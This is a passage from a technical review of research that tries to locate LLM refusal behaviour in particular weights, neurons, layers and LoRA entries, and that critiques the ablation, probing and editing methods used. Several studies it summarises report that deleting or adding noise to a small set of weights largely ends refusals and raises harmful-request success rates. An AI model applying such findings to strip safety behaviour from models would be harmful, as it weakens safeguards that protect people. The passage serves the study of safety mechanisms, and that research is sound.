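Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR* (2025), apply a similar decomposition to LoRA matrices. They start from the base version of Llama-3-8B and train LoRA weights for safety on 2,000 preference examples. They then exaggerate the result. If $W_0$ stands for the LoRA weights after supervised fine-tuning and $W_a$ for those after preference tuning, they use

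$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0),$$

with $\beta = 0.9$, which extends the effect of preference tuning by a further 90%. They reduce the rank of the resulting matrices and select the largest entries, by default 20% of them. Such a region shows where a particular course of safety training made its largest changes. Refusals may also depend on pretrained weights that the LoRA matrices leave as they were, and this search cannot find those.

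Yi and colleagues also ran SNIP and Wanda on the exaggerated model and found that the three methods' selections overlapped by more than 0.6 in each layer. In that comparison each method selected about 30% of the weights, so random selections would overlap by about 0.3. The overlap is above chance, but only by a factor of about two, and all three methods used the same data and the same model, whose safety training had been amplified.

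### Neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, score whole rows and columns. They delete a neuron $N$, run a harmful query $x$ through the model, and measure how far the layer's output vector $h(x)$ moves:

$$\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2 .$$

A neuron is active for that query if the distance reaches a preset threshold $\epsilon$. The safety neurons are those active for every harmful query in the dataset. The method needs no example responses, and adding a query can only shrink the set.

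This definition does not require a safety neuron to be inactive on harmless queries, so a neuron the model needs for all text could qualify. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues check for this afterwards by deleting the safety neurons, about 0.5% of the total. This raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Average accuracy on a knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by 1.7 and 3.0 points. Deleting the same number of random neurons from the Llama 2 model raised the success rate only to 6.0%.

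They report that the safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters, differ considerably between languages, and are mostly in attention (77% in Llama-2-7B-Chat). The safety neurons in early layers matter most. Deleting those in the first 10 of the 32 layers ended nearly all refusals in that model, as did deleting those in the first 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they worked backwards from the last layer, refusals continued until they had deleted almost all the safety neurons.

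The 77% partly reflects how they count. For MLP neurons, their fast version of the score measures the change in the layer's output. For attention neurons, it measures the change in the attention pattern, the proportions in which the layer mixes information from different tokens. Applying one threshold to both compares quantities in different units. According to Li, Su and colleagues, the released code instead selects a fixed number of top neurons per matrix for each query. In Llama-3-8B, that quota covers about 24% of the rows of the query matrix but 14% of the neurons in an MLP matrix.

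Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compare a model before and after safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B first on general conversations and then, by preference tuning, on a harmlessness dataset. A neuron's change score is the root mean square difference between its activations $a$ in the two versions, over all $T$ tokens of the responses:

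$$c_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(a_{i,t}^{\text{before}} - a_{i,t}^{\text{after}}\bigr)^2}.$$

Researchers tested the top neurons by replacing their activations with those from the safer model as the less safe model wrote each token. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons recovered more than 90% of the effect of safety training. On a harm scale where lower is safer, the Llama 2 model's score fell from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for the fully trained version. Replacing the activations of random neurons, matched layer by layer, had no such effect.

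The 20,000 neurons make up 5.7%, 4.4% and 2.9% of the MLP neurons in the three models, which is where "about 5%" comes from. In Llama 2, each neuron has 4,096 weights in each of three matrices, so the selection covers about 246 million weights, or 3.5% of the model. Chen and colleagues could not have found safety neurons in attention because they searched only the MLP. Their tuning method also rescaled activations only there, so all the safety they added came through the MLP.

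### Whole layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, claim that a few consecutive layers in the middle of a model are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. In the first of two search stages, they take pairs of requests and measure how similar the model's internal vectors are after each layer, using the cosine of the angle between them. Pairs of two normal requests and pairs of one normal and one malicious request have similar scores in the early layers, but the scores then diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes the same pattern across several aligned models, with a gap that opens in the middle layers, widens steeply and then levels off.

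In the second stage, Li, Yao and colleagues set the boundaries by multiplying all the weights in a candidate block of layers by a constant and counting how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Amplifying layers that matter for safety should produce more of these refusals, while adding an irrelevant layer to the block should weaken the effect. In seminar slides on the paper, Baek gives the final ranges as layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6–11 in Gemma-2B and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. The seven layers identified in Llama 3 contain about 1.5 billion weights, almost a fifth of the model.

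The evidence is stronger for the first stage than for the second. Li, Su and colleagues repeated the first stage with ten datasets and found consistent layers. They could not reproduce the second stage. Their count of wrongful refusals did not match the published count, and three datasets did not all lead to the same set of layers. The first stage alone cannot support the claim, because it shows where the model's vectors begin to differ but not which weights turn that difference into a refusal.

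*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses a similar scaling test and identifies a single layer in each model, the 13th in Llama 3 and the 18th in Qwen2.5. The test rescales weights one layer at a time, starting at the 11th on the grounds that earlier layers lack safety awareness, so it skips most of the range 6–12.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Each of these studies chose the size of its region by testing or by a preset value, rather than deriving it from a theory of how refusal works. Wei and colleagues searched a grid of values for $p$ and $q$ and reported combinations that ended refusals while keeping accuracy acceptable. Their headline figures, 3% of weights and 100 ranks, are upper limits they set for comparing their methods. Chen and colleagues stopped at 20,000 neurons because that number restored most of the safety. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues preset a threshold, Yi and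 colleagues use 20% as a default, and Li, Yao and colleagues adjust the boundaries of their block, using wrongful refusals to find the best fit.

Qi, Wu and colleagues show most clearly what happens as the cut-off moves, because they tried five values. This is the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench after noise in the top-ranked weights:

| Share of weights with noise | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
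|---|---|---|
| none | 15.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 42.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.5% | 56.2% | 21.8% |
| 1% | 59.1% | 24.2% |
| 3% | 61.3% | 32.4% |
| 5% | 62.0% | 36.2% |

In the Llama model, most of the effect comes from the first 0.1%, while in the Qwen model the rate is still climbing at 5%. Neither column shows a point where the region ends, so the 1% they use later is a round number rather than a measured boundary.

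Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose suddenly once they had deleted 0.3% of the neurons. This jump may not mark a natural boundary between neurons that matter for safety and those that don't. If a model refuses whenever some internal quantity exceeds a threshold, harmful answers would jump when the quantity fell below that threshold, even if each deletion reduced it by the same small amount. The next neurons to be deleted could then be as relevant as the last ones deleted before the jump.

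A principled definition is easy to write down. Let $H$ be the rate of harmful compliance and $U$ the accuracy on ordinary tasks, and look for the smallest set $R$ such that

$$H(\theta_{\setminus R}) - H(\theta) \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad U(\theta) - U(\theta_{\setminus R}) \le \varepsilon.$$

Researchers would still have to choose $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, and they cannot check every subset of 7 billion weights. A ranking gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest set whose deletion satisfies both conditions. If deleting a certain 3% satisfies them, the smallest such set is no larger than 3% of the weights.

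### How far the locations conflict

| Study | Unit | Claimed size | Claimed location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | single weight | under 3% of weights | all layers, with safety and utility more distinct in the MLP |
| Wei and colleagues | rank | about 2.5% of ranks | all layers, with the same tendency |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | neuron | under 1% of parameters | mostly attention, early layers |
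| Chen and colleagues | MLP neuron | 2.9–5.7% of MLP neurons | MLP (the only part searched) |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | layer | 5–9 consecutive layers | middle of the model |
| Yi and colleagues | LoRA weight | 20% of LoRA weights | within the LoRA matrices |
| Qi, Wu and colleagues | single weight | 1%, with 0.1–5% tested | middle-layer value matrices and MLPs in dense models, late MLPs in mixture-of-experts models |

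The sizes conflict less than they seem to, because they are shares of different totals and an upper bound of 3% is compatible with a sufficient set of 0.5%.

The "early" and "middle" layers also overlap. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 16 layers that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues call "early" include all of layers 6–12. The findings still conflict somewhat, because in their experiment the safety neurons in the earliest layers could sustain refusals after most of the later safety neurons were gone. If layers 6–12 were essential for detecting malice, refusals should have failed sooner.

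Studies disagree about the roles of attention and the MLP largely because their methods differ. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, who report that attention dominates, do not exclude neurons that ordinary tasks need. Wei and colleagues do exclude utility weights, which overlap with safety weights most in attention. Both findings could be right about Llama-2-7B-Chat if its refusals rely heavily on attention weights that also serve other purposes.

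Qi, Wu and colleagues contrast two kinds of model. Dense models use all their weights for every token. In mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. Qi, Wu and colleagues add up the scores within each layer, so parts with many weights count for more. This could help explain why experts stand out in models that consist mostly of experts. Size can't explain why the value matrices stand out, though, because in Llama-3-8B each has only about 4 million of its layer's 218 million weights.

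According to Baek, the gap between normal and malicious requests that marks the safety layers was absent from the pretrained models, which fits the claim that safety regions come from safety training. The results of Qi, Wu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with that claim. They added noise to the top 0.1% of weights ranked by ESI in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, which had no explicit safety training, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 55.1% to 73.5%. Adding noise to the weights selected by the older scores changed the rate by no more than one percentage point. The base model already refused some requests, and ESI identified weights that those refusals depended on.

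The same selection can also look crucial or minor depending on the intervention. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ended most refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by deleting about 0.5% of its neurons, which they chose with a scoring method. Qi, Wu and colleagues used the same score to choose 1% of the model's parameters, but added noise to them instead of deleting them. The success rate of harmful requests rose only from 15.3% to 28.5%, the smallest effect of any score they tested.

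## What removing weights can and cannot show

Most searches for a safety region end with the same test: remove the region and see whether the model stops refusing. In the earlier notation, with $S$ as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $U$ as its accuracy on ordinary tasks, a set of weights $R$ can have three properties:

- $R$ is necessary for refusal if $S(\theta_{\setminus R})$ is far below $S(\theta)$.
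- $R$ is sufficient if a base model refuses about as often as the aligned model once it receives the aligned model's values for the weights in $R$ and no others.
- $R$ is specific to refusal if $U(\theta_{\setminus R})$ is close to $U(\theta)$.

Deleting weights can test whether safe behaviour depends on them and whether they matter specifically for safety, but not whether they are sufficient for safe behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested a form of sufficiency by copying neuron activations from a safer model into a less safe one.

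Papers often argue that because removing $R$ ends refusals, $R$ carries refusal. This needs at least three further premises, and anyone who wants to use the result to edit or protect a model needs a fourth:

1. The model lost refusal itself, not a broader ability that refusal depends on.
2. Weights outside $R$ that seem unimportant when removed do not carry refusal too.
3. The removal took away what $R$ contributes and did nothing else.
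4. The place where removal ends refusals is also the place to change or protect them.

### Losing refusal, or losing something it needs

Refusing a request takes general language ability, so damaging that ability can also stop refusals. When Wei and colleagues deleted weights at random from Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy fell below 0.5 once 10% of the weights were gone, and safety declined noticeably. A fall in refusals is therefore weak evidence that the deleted weights had a specific role in safety.

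Neurologists have the same problem with lesions, areas of damaged brain tissue. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient who could barely speak but still understood much of what people said to him. This is called a single dissociation, where damage impairs one ability and spares another. The damaged area might serve speech, or speaking might just be harder than understanding and fail first after any serious damage. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage elsewhere who spoke fluently but understood little. Together the two cases form a double dissociation, which difficulty alone can't explain because speaking would have to be both harder and easier than understanding.

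Suppose a model's refusals and ordinary tasks draw on one pool of ten interchangeable units, and refusals need eight of them while ordinary tasks need five. Deleting any four units would end refusals and leave ordinary tasks intact, even though no unit is specific to safety. No deletion in this model could impair ordinary tasks without also ending refusals.

Wei and colleagues and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues each mainly showed a single dissociation. In the second study, deleting the same number of random neurons barely weakened refusals, which is evidence against the neurons being interchangeable. A double dissociation would also require a set of weights whose removal harms ordinary performance but leaves refusals intact. Such a set is hard to find if "ordinary performance" means language in general, because a model that can't write can't refuse either. A narrower ability, such as arithmetic,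 would make a fairer comparison. Orgad and colleagues compared narrower abilities by pruning weights, and found that refusing and producing harmful content depend on largely different weights.

The analogy with lesions has limits. Strokes and injuries damage whatever tissue they reach, whereas an experimenter chooses which weights to delete. Wei and colleagues chose their cut-offs by looking at the results, so the dissociation they found is partly a product of their search. Experimenters also have advantages over neurologists. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note that researchers know a network's full structure exactly and can intervene on it as often as they like. A patient may have months to relearn a lost skill, but a model with fixed weights learns nothing after a deletion, so any compensation by other parts happens within the same forward pass.

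### Two weights that look irrelevant one at a time

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when $w_1 + w_2 > 0.5$. Training has set both weights to 1, and the loss on the refusal is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-10(w_1 + w_2 - 0.5)}\right).$$

The derivative with respect to either weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{10}{1 + e^{10(w_1+w_2-0.5)}} = -\frac{10}{1+e^{15}} \approx -0.000003.$$

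Each weight is 1, so its SNIP score, the size of the weight times its gradient, is also about 0.000003. Actually deleting weights gives very different numbers.

| Deleted | $w_1 + w_2$ | Does the model refuse? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | yes | 0.0000003 |
| one weight | 1 | yes | 0.007 |
| both weights | 0 | no | 5.007 |

The gradient underestimates the effect of deleting one weight by a factor of about 2,000, because the loss is almost flat at the trained weights. Deleting both weights has about 750 times the effect of deleting one. Either weight is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary, but at least one must remain. In the earlier toy model, where refusal depended on the product $w_1 w_2$, each weight was necessary and neither was sufficient.

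A search that ranks single weights would miss both $w_1$ and $w_2$. A weight that only affects the wording of refusals, with a score of 0.001, would score more than 300 times higher than either. Testing pairs would reveal the dependence, because deleting $w_2$ raises the loss by 5 once $w_1$ is gone. But a model with 7 billion weights has about 25 billion billion pairs, too many to test exhaustively.

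Adversarial prompts can also reveal a weight's contribution when deleting the weight alone does not. If an adversarial prompt lowers the sum by 0.7, the intact model still refuses because 1.3 is above the threshold. With one weight also deleted, the sum is 0.3 and the model complies. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model. Deleting 0.93% of its weights raised the success rate of harmful requests to only 16% in ordinary use. When they also added adversarial text and removed the standing safety instructions, the rate was 92%, although the intact model had resisted the same adversarial text. Whether a set of weights counts as necessary therefore depends on the prompts in the test.

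### Backup behaviour

In the two-weight example, $w_2$ contributes the same amount whether or not $w_1$ is there. In trained models, removing one component also changes what later components produce. The best-studied case involves attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each compare queries and keys separately. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, predicts "Mary" as the recipient when given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. Three heads directly contribute much of the output signal for that name.

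*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's preference for the right name as a difference in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Disabling the three heads changed the preference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Disabling all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

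They also proved that a backup which is completely dormant in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as an irrelevant component. In that case, no score built from those quantities, such as SNIP or Wanda, can distinguish the two. Their alternative measures each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. However, the method requires a known set of main components, and for refusal that set is in dispute.

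Backup behaviour also occurs in larger models. McGrath and colleagues studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random components during training and was a suspected cause of backup behaviour.

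Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several model families when they disabled single heads on ordinary text. It was partial and erratic: on some tokens the model barely compensated, and on others it overcorrected. Some of the compensation, perhaps 30%, came from normalisation, a step that divides the model's internal vector by a number $N$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the step divides by a smaller number $N'$ and enlarges everything that is left. If the head directly contributed $d$ to a logit $\ell$, removing it changes the logit by approximately

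$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{N}{N'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{N}{N'}\,d.$$

With $\ell = 10$, $d = 0.5$ and a ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the head's removal.

If a model still refuses after researchers delete a region of its weights, they cannot conclude that the region was irrelevant, since other components may have compensated. Deletion can also lead them to underestimate the set of weights that support refusal, because it misses backups that have little effect in the intact model.

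### Zeroing, averaging and resampling

To remove a component, a researcher has to replace its output, usually with zero, with its average output over some set of prompts (mean ablation), or with its output on a different prompt (resampling). Different replacements can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a component outputs 5 on harmful prompts and 3 on harmless ones. Later parts of the model refuse if the value is above 4.5, and they need at least 2 to write fluent text. On a harmful prompt, the replacements have these effects:

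| Replacement | Value | Refuses? | Fluent? | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | yes | yes | +1 |
| average over harmful prompts | 5 | yes | yes | +1 |
| average over both kinds, equally | 4 | no | yes | 0 |
| output on a harmless prompt | 3 | no | yes | −1 |
| zero | 0 | no | no | −4 |

Most safety studies set weights to zero, which for a whole neuron amounts to zeroing its output. Zeroing a component can make it seem necessary for language in general. Replacing its output with the average over harmful prompts alone can make it seem irrelevant, because the signal that matters is the same in all of those prompts and the average preserves it.

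The last column uses a scale from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. If $a$ is the component's normal output, $a'$ its output on a matched prompt of the opposite kind and $v$ the replacement, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{v - (a + a')/2}{(a - a')/2}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and −1 reverses it. Here zeroing gives a dose of −4, far outside the range the two kinds of prompt produce, so the model's resulting behaviour may be weak evidence of what the component normally does.

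Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter for the GPT-2 name task. Earlier researchers had tested whether a proposed circuit, a set of components said to perform the task, was sufficient by replacing everything outside it with averages. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues varied the replacement values, the tokens affected, and whether they cut whole components or single connections, the same circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

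They also examined a tiny transformer whose exact algorithm they knew. One connection in it carried only the positions of tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection was essential when they zeroed it, because that destroyed the positional information, but irrelevant when they resampled it, because that preserved the information. Both results are correct because the two tests measure different things. A researcher studying refusals must likewise decide whether "carrying refusal" includes what is common to all prompts or only what distinguishes harmful ones.

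Ahmad and colleagues questioned the usual account of backup behaviour, in which a backup switches on when something fails. They had four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge whether statements were true, found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the effect, and varied the strength of those neurons' signal, $\lambda$. As the signal weakens, the contribution of a backup of this kind should stay flat and then rise. In 68 of the 81 cases tested, the contribution of the later component changed along a straight line, $c + \gamma\lambda$. In 52 of these $\gamma$ was negative, so the component already opposed the main neurons in the intact model. Suppose the main neurons add 4 to the correct answer and an opposing component subtracts 1.5. Removing the main signal also removes the opposition, so the total falls by 2.5 rather than 4, and the difference of 1.5 looks like repair.

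This account conflicts with the idea of dormant backups, even on the GPT-2 name task. Of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test there, seven followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Their lines predicted intermediate doses fairly well, but they chose components whose weights had a readable link to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold more widely. Neither group studied refusals. At least some reasoning models do have components that oppose refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports that disabling about 3% of attention heads, chosen because they suppressed refusal, cut harmful outputs to below 10%.

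Reasonable choices of method can change where an analysis locates a behaviour in a model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 analyses of the GPT-2 name task, varying the search method, replacement method, score and other settings, and summarised the resulting circuits in short statements about their size and location. Among the 7,561 analyses that produced a statement, pairs disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. Standardising the replacement method reduced disagreement only to 70.1%, while standardising the score reduced it to 59.4%. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The study covers one small model and one task, but choices of method could also explain the differences between published safety regions.

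### Information that a probe can read

Instead of removing components, a researcher can train a probe on each one and call the components with the most accurate probes the safety region. Wei and colleagues tried this on the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat, training and testing one probe per head with 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions. More than half the probes were over 95% accurate on held-out instructions, and even the worst was 78% accurate.

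They then removed between 10 and 300 of the highest-scoring heads. For the same remaining accuracy on ordinary tasks, this weakened refusals less than removing the safety weights that were not also utility weights. The comparison isn't entirely fair to probing, which selects whole heads of about 2 million weights each, while the other method selects individual weights. But probes could hardly have singled out a region when more than 500 heads scored over 95%.

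The result makes sense because each layer of a transformer adds to a shared vector. Once an early layer has written a signal there, every later head can receive it, including heads that don't use it. Suppose a head computes $h$, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 otherwise, and ten later heads copy $h$ into directions that nothing else reads. A probe would score 100% on all eleven, but deleting the ten copies would not change the model's output. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different datasets, so a probe could have picked up differences in topic or wording.

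### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers who want to change a behaviour often assume that they should first find where it is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on facts, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the name of the building reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original internal vectors at one group of layers and sees how much of the probability returns:

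$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

If restoring certain layers brought the probability back to 0.5, the effect there would be 0.54.

Next they used ROME, a method that changes one MLP matrix, to make the model give a chosen false answer for each of 652 facts, and they tried the edits at different layers. If tracing identified the best place to edit, edits should work best where the tracing effect was largest. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

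One reason is that edits worked almost everywhere, with average success above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. Where information sits during a calculation and where a change is most effective are separate questions, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

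Of the later tests, the one most relevant to safety is about truthfulness. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding a simple "truthful" direction at those heads made answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had little effect. They then used preference tuning to find the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these edits, the selected heads and many random sets all worked about as well as tuning the attention output matrices throughout the model. This weakens the first comparison as evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. When they edited single heads chosen at random, 5 of 24 worked as well, and none of the five had a high probe score.

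There is also evidence that location does matter for erasing information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of invented people while letting those details change only randomly chosen weights, so they knew which weights stored the details. Leading unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, mostly missed these weights. The models' answers suggested success, but attacks could bring the details back. Given the correct weights, even a simple method erased the details thoroughly. Causal tracing may have failed to guide edits partly because it finds the wrong place. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a possible reason. Tracing can favour components that extract a fact for output, while a lasting edit may need to change the earlier layers that look it up.

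None of these experiments tested refusals, and the two lines of work suggest different results for them. Ordinary safety training can change weights throughout a model, so refusal has no known storage site like the one Boglioni and colleagues created. The truthfulness result is more worrying, because safety studies usually compare their region with random weights deleted or replaced in the same simple way. In that kind of comparison, Wang and Veitch's selected heads easily outperformed random ones, and they lost their advantage only when the edits were optimised. Deleting weights shows which ones a model's refusals depend on now, whereas optimised edits show which ones could change its behaviour. Fine-tuning is itself an optimised edit, so it could weaken refusals through weights that no deletion experiment would have picked out.

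## Whether different datasets lead to the same region

Every search for safety weights starts from a particular set of harmful prompts. If refusal depends on specific weights in the model, a search that starts from a different set should find the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues call this requirement convergent identifiability. If $R(D)$ is the region that a search finds using identification dataset $D$, then $R(D) = R(D')$ must hold for any two datasets, even if one is about drugs and the other about cybercrime.

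Deletion experiments on one region can test the other two requirements, that the region affects safety behaviour (reliability) and that it doesn't affect other abilities (locality). Testing convergence requires at least two searches. Convergence counts in favour of a region only if the region already passes the other two tests, because a search that always returned the largest 1% of a model's weights would converge perfectly even though it had nothing to do with safety.

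Most of the original searches used a single dataset. Wei and colleagues drew several samples but did not compare the resulting regions.

### Ten datasets, four methods

In a study presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Li and colleagues reran four published methods with ten datasets each, including the method's original dataset. For the three methods that score components, the other nine were samples of equal size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions. The datasets had 128 examples for single weights, 200 for neurons and 2,000 for LoRA weights.

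They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of items in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_{10}|}{|R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_{10}|}.$$

IoU ranges from 0 for regions with nothing in common to 1 for identical regions. The ranges below cover different models and, for single weights, cut-offs from 1% to 9% of each matrix. The last column gives the IoU after removing the weights or neurons that score highest on ordinary instructions.

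| Search | Models | IoU of ten regions | IoU without utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP (weight times gradient) | Llama-2 chat (7B and 13B), Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda (weight times input) | the same four | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights | Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| LoRA weights | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |
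| LoRA weights | Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The figure of 0.01 may partly reflect how LoRA stores an update, which is as the product $BA$ of two matrices. Doubling a column of $B$ and halving the matching row of $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged but can change which entries of $B$ and $A$ are largest. Two training runs could therefore produce similar updates but different regions.

Li, Su and colleagues could not replicate the layer search, so there was no region to compare across datasets. The original code for counting wrongful refusals was unavailable, so they used GPT-4 to identify them, and its judgments agreed closely with a human rater's. They then enlarged the block of rescaled layers one layer at a time. A single continuous safety block should produce one peak in wrongful refusals. Across three datasets, they found peaks when the block ended at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama-2-7B-Chat,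 and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Far above chance, far below identity

An IoU of 0.29 is hard to judge without knowing what random selection would give. Two random sets that each contain a share $q$ of the weights have about $q^2$ of all weights in common and cover $2q - q^2$ between them. At $q = 1\%$ their expected IoU is about 0.005. For $n$ random sets it is roughly

$$\frac{q^n}{1-(1-q)^n}.$$

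For ten sets that each contain 1% of the weights, the overlap expected by chance is about $10^{-19}$, so in a model with 7 billion weights the ten sets would almost certainly share none. At the 9% cut-off, the expected overlap is $6 \times 10^{-11}$. The LoRA search selects 20% of the entries, which gives about $10^{-7}$, so even the result for Mistral is tens of thousands of times higher than chance.

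However, even unrelated datasets can give an IoU above chance, because SNIP and Wanda both multiply a quantity that depends on the prompts by $|W|$, the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset. Suppose 1% of the weights have size 10 and the rest have size 1, and the quantity that depends on the prompts varies at random between 1 and 5 from one dataset to the next. The large weights then score between 10 and 50, and the others between 1 and 5. The top 1% is therefore the same for every dataset, and the IoU is 1.

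Wanda's regions may agree better than SNIP's because the dataset has fewer ways to change Wanda's ranking of the weights. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the prompts affect Wanda's scores only through 4,096 input norms, one for each column, whereas SNIP uses a separate gradient for each of the 16.8 million weights. Higher agreement therefore does not necessarily mean that Wanda is better at finding the weights responsible for safety.

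A fairer baseline would draw random weights with the same magnitudes as the selected ones. Orgad and colleagues used such a control in their pruning experiments, matching the number of weights in each part of the model and the distribution of their magnitudes. Deleting these random weights left harmful output unchanged. They used the control to test the effect of deletion, but the same sampling method could be used to measure how much overlap comes from weight magnitude alone.

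The utility results offer another comparison. Subtracting random weights would shrink the intersection and the union in about the same proportion, leaving the IoU roughly where it was. If subtracting the utility region lowers the IoU from $J$ to $J'$, that region must contain at least

$$\frac{J - J'}{J\,(1 - J')}$$

of the weights common to all ten safety regions. For Llama-2-7B-Chat with both cut-offs at 1%, SNIP's IoU falls from 0.29 to 0.20, so at least 39% of the common weights are also utility weights. Wanda's falls from 0.57 to 0.31, which implies at least 66%. For neurons it falls from 0.62 to 0.16, implying at least 88%. Much of what the ten harmful datasets agree on, then, is machinery that ordinary instructions would have selected too.

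### What a ten-way score hides

Adding a dataset can remove weights from the intersection and add weights to the union, but never the reverse. A ten-way IoU therefore can't be higher than the IoU of any two of the ten regions. If each region has 100 weights, with 80 shared by all ten and 20 found in no other, any two regions have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. All ten together have an IoU of 80/280, or 0.29, the same as SNIP's result in Llama-2-7B-Chat at the 1% cut-off.

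So a ten-way IoU of 0.29 is compatible with either a large stable core or a small one. The ten regions could share as few as 31 of every 100 weights, if they drew the other 69 from a slightly larger common pool.

The difference between pairwise and ten-way scores also helps explain a result that seems to contradict the study. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts to select MLP neurons, then retrains only those neurons to strengthen refusals. The neurons selected with two harmful datasets had an average IoU of 0.90 across ten models. At that level, two regions of equal size share about 95% of their members. If the regions from eight more datasets all contained that same 95%, and the rest of each region were different, the ten-way IoU would be 0.65, close to the 0.62 in the table for neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

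Behrouzi and colleagues' figure is also limited because they kept the harmless prompts the same, so the two probes shared half of the contrast they learned. Changing only the random seed used to train the probe lowered the IoU to 0.77 on average, and to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute this drop mainly to redundant neurons and neurons near the cut-off. Changing both the prompts and the seed would probably produce less agreement than changing either alone.

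### Similar prompts, similar regions

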